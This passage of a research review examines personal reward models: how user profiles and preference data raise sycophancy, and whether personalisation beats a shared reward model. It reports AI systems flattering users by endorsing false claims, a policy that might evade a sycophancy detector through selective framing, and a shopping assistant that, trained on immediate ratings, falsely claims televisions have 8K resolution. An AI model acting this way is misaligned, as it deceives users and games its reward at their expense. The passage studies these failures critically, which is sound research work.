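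The guarantee only prevents an increase, so an assistant that already endorses false claims 30% of the time will keep doing so. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect that a claim is false and that an answer endorses it. Checking tenancy law could show whether Ana's claim about her deposit is false, but no such check exists for whether she was right to shout at her sister. An optimised policy may also learn to endorse claims in ways the detector misses, such as selective framing.

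Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports an attempt to remove the bias from reward models' internal activations. The intervention could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

### What personal context does without a reward model

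Telling a language model about a person can make it agree with them more, even without a personal reward model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, making 90 queries each on average. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

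Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's past conversations, and with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student based on those conversations. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
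| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain part of their effect. Unrelated synthetic conversations also raised the rate of agreement for three of the models, by 5 to 15 points, so some of the increase does not depend on information about the user. A model's agreement with a student did not vary significantly with how well it understood the student's personality. But when models explained political topics, their answers moved closer to the student's views only if they had inferred those views accurately.

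Agreement in this test was always inappropriate by the Reddit users' standards. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) use a wider range of claims, including valid ones, and count agreement as a failure only where the claim needs correction or qualification. They apply the same standard to three possible sources of sycophancy.

The first source is human preference data. In three large datasets, people chose the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own prompts, so this difference fits the conjecture about people who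 both write the prompts and judge the answers, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

The second source of inappropriate agreement is the scoring instructions given to language models that judge answers during training. The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to encourage agreement. Training a small model on instructions that emphasised these values produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than training on instructions that played them down.

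Personal context had the largest effect. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. Agreement rose in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement. When that conversation came between the profile and the question, the profile's effect fell to 3.87 points.

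These users were synthetic, and the researchers wrote the questions to provoke agreement with particular profiles, so the figures aren't an estimate of how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. They do suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for factual correction.

### Is wanting agreement a legitimate preference?

An approved answer doesn't always serve the person who approved it, since people can choose on impulse what they wouldn't endorse on reflection. But some people want warmth and reassurance, and a developer who trains it away is overriding their wishes. Ana, for example, may want comfort after a bereavement rather than a list of errors in how she planned the funeral. Sharma and colleagues similarly note that relying on someone else's judgement isn't harmful in itself.

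Continued use doesn't show that a system serves a person either. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, how much people enjoyed the relationship-seeking AI diverged from how much they wanted to keep using it, and the researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. An average effect near zero doesn't rule out benefits for some people, but it does make wanting to return weak evidence of having benefited.

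Warmth and agreement can also be separated. Suppose all of Ana's favourite answers have been both warm and agreeable. The system could offer her a choice between a warm correction of her mistake and a curt endorsement of it. If she picks the correction, the system can be warm without repeating her errors. If she picks the endorsement even when told that it is wrong, that is much stronger evidence that she wants agreement for its own sake, but it still doesn't justify putting a false deadline in her letter.

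Ratings given after the consequences are known can expose approval that the person later regrets. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products while the simulated customer did not. The true value was −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked a required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. A suitable purchase had a higher value the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. Training on ratings given right after the conversation raised satisfaction but pushed the true value below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

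When the raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving their ratings, satisfaction and true value rose together. An assistant can inflate a customer's expectations by saying that a television has 8K resolution, but the claim doesn't change the picture the customer sees. Liang and colleagues also report better outcomes and higher satisfaction in a study with human participants.

Delayed ratings work only if people find out what went wrong. In Claude's feedback data, Sharma and colleagues found that ratings were well below average when users showed signs of regret, for instance over a message Claude had drafted for them. But ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false. Asking those users again a month later might produce the same high rating.

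Later outcomes, such as whether the landlord returned the deposit or the tax office rejected the form, avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the person believes. A service could test whether agreement affects these outcomes by randomly varying how readily the assistant challenges Ana on matters where either approach is acceptable. But one person provides little evidence. If 60% of her tasks succeed with one approach and 80% with the other, twenty tasks with each would estimate the 20-point difference with a standard error of 14 points. The service would have to combine results from many people, and could then use them as a prior for Ana.

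Questions with known answers give a faster test. The developer can ask the assistant the same factual question with the user suggesting the right answer, a wrong answer or none, and run each version with and without Ana's personal reward model. If the reward model changes only the tone and length, it may be serving a preference. If it makes the assistant endorse more wrong answers, it is increasing approval by making the answers less accurate. Adding a sentence about distress or money trouble, as Jiang and colleagues did, would show whether the effect grows when Ana is vulnerable. The test doesn't work for personal advice with no agreed answer, so there the developer has to rely on delayed ratings and later outcomes, which take longer to collect.

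## Do personal reward models beat a shared one in practice?

Personal reward models beat a shared one by wide margins in tests on simulated people with opposing tastes. With real people, the advantage is usually a few percentage points, and in some comparisons there is none. Nearly all of this evidence consists of averages across people, because one person rarely gives enough feedback to show whether a personal model works for them.

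### The precision of one person's score

Suppose Ana makes ten new choices, and her personal reward model predicts seven of them correctly. Its measured accuracy is 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 40% to 89%, so the model may be no better than guessing.

Showing that a personal model beats a shared one takes far more data. Suppose the two models disagree on a fifth of all pairs, and the personal model is right on about five eighths of those. It is then 5 percentage points more accurate overall, but only about two in every ten choices help show which model is better. Ana would have to make about 300 choices before a 5-point lead was twice its standard error. With ten choices each from 139 people, the standard error of the average lead is only 1.2 points. A developer can therefore show that personalisation works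 on average for a group long before showing that it works for Ana.

Trying many methods on one person adds a winner's curse. If eight methods each have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors, the highest score among them on a test of ten choices will average about 89%.

### How much is there to gain?

Dong and colleagues describe the possible gain from personal reward models as the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the limit set by each person's consistency. The shared model's accuracy is already high if people agree. Consistency sets the upper limit because no model can predict choices that contradict each other.

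The comparison covered eight methods, including an existing reward model with no further training, on three datasets. P-SOUPS is a synthetic dataset in which simulated people have opposed tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. In the version of PersonalLLM used here, each simulated person is an existing reward model. The third dataset, Reddit TLDR, is the only one with choices from real people.

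| Dataset | People | Pairs with any disagreement | Each person's match with the majority vote | Shared model | Separate model per person | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 51–59% | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 33–93% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| Reddit TLDR | 5 real | 49% | 81–87% | 64% | 62% | 68% |

One method performed best on all three datasets. It learns a code for each person and also trains on everyone's choices under one generic code. Its 37-point lead over the shared model on P-SOUPS reflects the dataset's design, because people in it disagree about nearly every pair, which leaves little for a shared model to learn.

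Simulated people also never contradict themselves, so a model could in principle predict every choice. Dong and colleagues think that real people's consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. If that caps accuracy at 90%, a perfect personal model of the TLDR labellers would beat their majority vote by only 3 to 9 points, depending on the labeller. The winning method actually beat the shared model by 4 points and the existing reward model by 3. With 1,000 training comparisons instead of 35,000, it scored 57%, below the shared model's 59%.

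For new users, Dong and colleagues ran a separate test with simulated people from PersonalLLM.

| Method | 30 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar existing user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Shared model, fine-tuned on the newcomer's choices | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 83% | 85% | 85% |

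Group Preference Optimization trains a small network on many people's choices to predict a person's preferences from a few examples. With 100 comparisons, it matched a separate model trained on the person's full data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same few choices did worse than no personalisation. The result is encouraging for methods that train a model to adapt, but even the smallest test used ten more comparisons per new person than Ana has made, and none of the answers were careless.

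Average accuracy can also hide poor predictions for the people who most need a personal model. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time, and the shared model predicted 35% of this user's choices, worse than a coin flip. The method with the best average accuracy predicted 57%, a separate model 71%, and Group Preference Optimization 81%. But Group Preference Optimization fell below 50% for two other users.

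Dong and colleagues also report that accuracy fell by up to 20% on the safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models score good answers above worse ones. They call this a personalisation tax, but the name is misleading because the shared model lost more accuracy than separate models did. After training on P-SOUPS, separate models' accuracy fell from 92% to 82% on safety and from 84% to 77% on reasoning, while the shared model's fell to 70% and 58%. The accuracy of a single model that takes each person's identifier as input fell to 70% and 54%. Training on TLDR left the separate models' scores almost unchanged. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on data that contains little about safety or reasoning, whether or not the model is personal.

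### From ranking answers to writing them

Rezk and colleagues ran a test with real people that was less favourable to personal models. They trained seven personal reward models on PRISM, starting from a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and adapted them to 139 new users. The shared model correctly predicted 77.9% of these users' choices, while the personal models predicted between 52.8% and 74.3%.

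Those figures come from one held-out choice per newcomer, so each has a sampling error of about 4 points. On all the held-out choices, the shared model still beat the best personal model, but by much less, 64.5% to 62.7%. A second shared model, which averages the reward over all the tokens in an answer, scored 59.2%, below four of the personal models. On Reddit TLDR, four of six personal models beat the main shared model, which scored 73.7%, and the best of them scored 87.0%.

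Rezk and colleagues then asked whether a reward model that ranks answers well also guides a language model well. They used the score from reward-guided decoding, which combines the reward with the language model's log-probability. They measured how often this score was higher for the answer the person had chosen, and compared that rate with the reward model's own accuracy.

The two measures often ranked methods differently. Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair of methods in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. On TLDR it ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model, so the method with the more accurate reward model also gave the better guided system in about 54% to 66% of pairs. One method ranked 77% of response pairs correctly by itself but only 50% to 55% when combined with the language model, which was worse than the language model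 without any reward. LoRe was an exception, with an accuracy of about 81% both alone and in combination.

One likely cause is that decoding needs scores for unfinished answers, while most reward models learn from complete ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because a shared model designed to score individual tokens had similar trouble.

Ranking existing answers correctly also doesn't guarantee good new ones. Rezk and colleagues built a dataset, Pref-LaMP, in which the system writes a title for a researcher's paper and the researcher's own title serves as the reference. They measured the word overlap between the two titles with ROUGE-1, which they scaled from 0 to 100.

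| Method | 0.5B parameters | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation or reward | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Guided by the shared reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Guided by the best personal reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
| Random past choices in the prompt | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved past choices in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

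Personal rewards added nothing to the shared reward at any language model size. In-context learning did worse than reward guidance with the two smaller models and better with the two larger ones, especially when the system retrieved relevant examples instead of picking them at random. With the 7-billion-parameter model, in-context learning with retrieved examples beat the best personal reward model by 2.9 points.

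This would not have shown up in a common test, in which the reward model that guided the writing also judges the result. When Rezk and colleagues ran that test, the main shared model scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although overlap with real titles rose by at most 1.6 points. At 7 billion parameters, one version of LoRe scored its own titles higher 96% of the time, while their average overlap fell from 45.5 to 41.1. The other personal models scored their own output higher 48% to 74% of the time.

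The study's language models are small by current standards, and it tests only one way of using a reward. Paper titles leave less room for taste than letters or explanations do. The losing title in each comparison belongs to another paper on a similar subject, so a model may be able to pick the winner by its fit to the abstract, without any information about the researcher. Retrieved examples could similarly raise the overlap by supplying technical terms that the researcher uses often.

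Results from other tests of generated text are mixed. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, generated up to 30 candidates per request and used reward models to choose the one closest to what the person had written. They show that the gain from choosing is roughly proportional to the correlation between a model's scores and true quality. On product reviews, personal models had a slightly higher average correlation than a shared one (0.43 against 0.40), yet the reviews they selected were worse. A quarter of the personal models had collapsed, giving almost the same score to every candidate, while the shared model did not collapse for anyone.

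Their remedy is to let each model also predict how noisy a score is, so that inconsistent examples count for less in training. With 30 candidates, this closed 51% to 84% of the gap between random and perfect selection across five writing tasks. But each task included only the 20 or 30 people with the longest histories. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested a ranking model that needs no labelled comparisons from the user. With 64 candidates to choose from, it did about as well as variational preference learning, which had such comparisons.

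### Do real people's choices contain a personal signal?

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) separate what a model learns about everyone from what it learns about each person. Their model gives each person the population's weights plus a personal deviation and, much like a hierarchical model, penalises large deviations. Setting all the deviations to zero shows how much they contribute.

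The test included 200 people from Community Alignment, a preference dataset collected in five countries. They had made a median of 225 comparisons each, more than ten times as many as Ana. The model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the existing reward model that supplied its features. Removing every personal deviation changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so almost all the improvement came from the shared part of the model. Personal deviations didn't help on the PRISM dataset either.

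Adapting the model to newcomers' own feedback did not improve its predictions. The shared part alone predicted 66.6% of their choices. Accuracy was 65.4% after adapting it to five comparisons and 66.1% after fifty. These differences are small enough to be mostly noise.

To check that the method could find personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues altered the PRISM data so that two groups had opposite tastes for one feature. The model's accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. The method can evidently detect strong, opposed preferences, but it might miss weaker ones. It might also miss preferences for features that the existing reward model's activations don't capture, since that model learned from pooled feedback.

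*Personalized RewardBench* suggests that outside information about the person could help more. Each of its 2,830 test cases contains a user's question, a list of what that user wanted from an answer, and two answers. The language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to meet the listed requirements and the other to avoid meeting them. Human raters scored how well the answers met the user's requirements, giving the first kind an average of at least 4.8 out of 5 and the second kind about 1.5.

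The best reward model tested reached 75.9% accuracy in its strongest subject with no information about the user. Gemini-3-Flash reached 98% to 99% when given the user's list of requirements. Five reward models fine-tuned on an existing preference dataset, most of them using personalisation methods, scored 49% to 68%. Putting users' raw histories into the prompt made general reward models less accurate. When a second model first turned the history into a list of likely requirements, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without any history.

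These results provide little evidence about learning from repeated choices, because each user contributes a single question. The test also partly measures general quality, since answers that met the requirements scored somewhat higher on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. This helps explain how models could do well without information about the user. Accuracy on the test only roughly predicted usefulness. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the text they helped produce was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning.

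### Why do the studies disagree?

The table collects results for real people's feedback, including two studies covered earlier.

| Data | Comparison by | Shared model | Best personal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TLDR, newcomers | Rezk and colleagues | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| Reddit TLDR, five labellers | Dong and colleagues | 64% | 68% |
| Chatbot Arena, newcomers | Xu and colleagues | 78.1% | 81.0% |
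| PRISM, newcomers | Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| PRISM, newcomers | Rezk and colleagues | 64.5% | 62.7% |
| Community Alignment, newcomers with 50 comparisons | Eldagla and colleagues | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The large lead in the first row is unusual. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in their version of TLDR as binary and stylistic, which would make them much easier to learn than a mixture of many tastes. Each of their newcomers also supplied 100 comparisons, versus 14.5 in PRISM. But the Community Alignment result shows that more data per person doesn't guarantee a gain.

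The underlying language model, or backbone, can matter more than personalisation. In *Personalized RewardBench*, a standard reward model trained without user histories scored 58% to 61% on an 8-billion-parameter backbone and 69% to 71% on a 3-billion-parameter one. That difference is larger than most of the gains in the table. A single method's score can vary just as much. PAL, which scored 87.0% in the first row, scored only about 57% on TLDR in Xu and colleagues' tests, which used an older 350-million-parameter model. A fair comparison has to give the shared and personal models the same backbone, data and tuning.

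Errors in data preparation can also create an apparent gain. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code formatted rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and chosen answers as ordinary text. A model could identify the chosen answer from its punctuation. Fixing this cut LoRe's held-out accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the existing reward model's. Correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the error had affected their published results, which casts further doubt on LoRe's reported 10-point lead on PRISM.

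PReF's results on PRISM are hard to compare with the others because, as Rezk and colleagues point out, they are based on simulated judgements instead of the participants' own choices.

### What does in-context learning avoid?

Putting Ana's past choices in the prompt requires no personal weights that could grow without limit, no learned reward that the system could exploit, and no λ to tune. A new choice can take effect immediately, and the developer can read the examples and delete outdated ones.

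A language model given examples can write well without being the best predictor of people's choices. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model with three retrieved examples predicted choices no better than chance. On Pref-LaMP, a 3-billion-parameter model with examples ranked 76% of pairs correctly, compared with 85% for the shared reward model, but wrote titles closer to the researchers' own. Examples may therefore be more useful than accurate reward scores for an assistant that only has to write.

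*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a person's past choices to write a description of that person, then adds it to the prompt of a language model that judges answers. On Chatbot Arena and PRISM, this improved the judges' predictions significantly but fine-tuned reward models only slightly.

A reward model may use a person's past comparisons without learning from the choices in them. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with a user's past comparisons in the prompt. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, so that the comparisons showed the opposite taste. On average, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the comparisons, but apparently relied on cues such as what the user had asked about. On one dataset, a model reached 97%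 accuracy on its training data but only 53% on new pairs, so including comparisons in the prompt hadn't prevented overfitting.

Their alternative uses each past choice to adjust a small part of the network directly, moving it towards the features of the chosen answer and away from those of the rejected one. With this method, swapping the labels changed 78% of correct predictions. Accuracy on the same dataset rose to 75%, compared with 50% for the shared model and 70% for Meta Reward Modeling. All the users were simulated. The models had at most about a billion parameters, and larger ones may use the labels better.

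In-context learning is also affected by problems in the feedback. If Ana's favourite answers were both short and correct, the examples don't show which quality she wanted. If the assistant selected every pair she saw, the examples reflect its earlier guesses about her. And if she tends to choose answers that agree with her, the examples may teach the assistant to agree. In the sycophancy experiments, user profiles in the prompt had that effect without a reward model.

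Developers can easily check any such system with Wang and colleagues' label swap, by reversing Ana's past choices in the prompt and asking for the kettle instructions again. If the answer is just as short, its brevity doesn't come from her choices.
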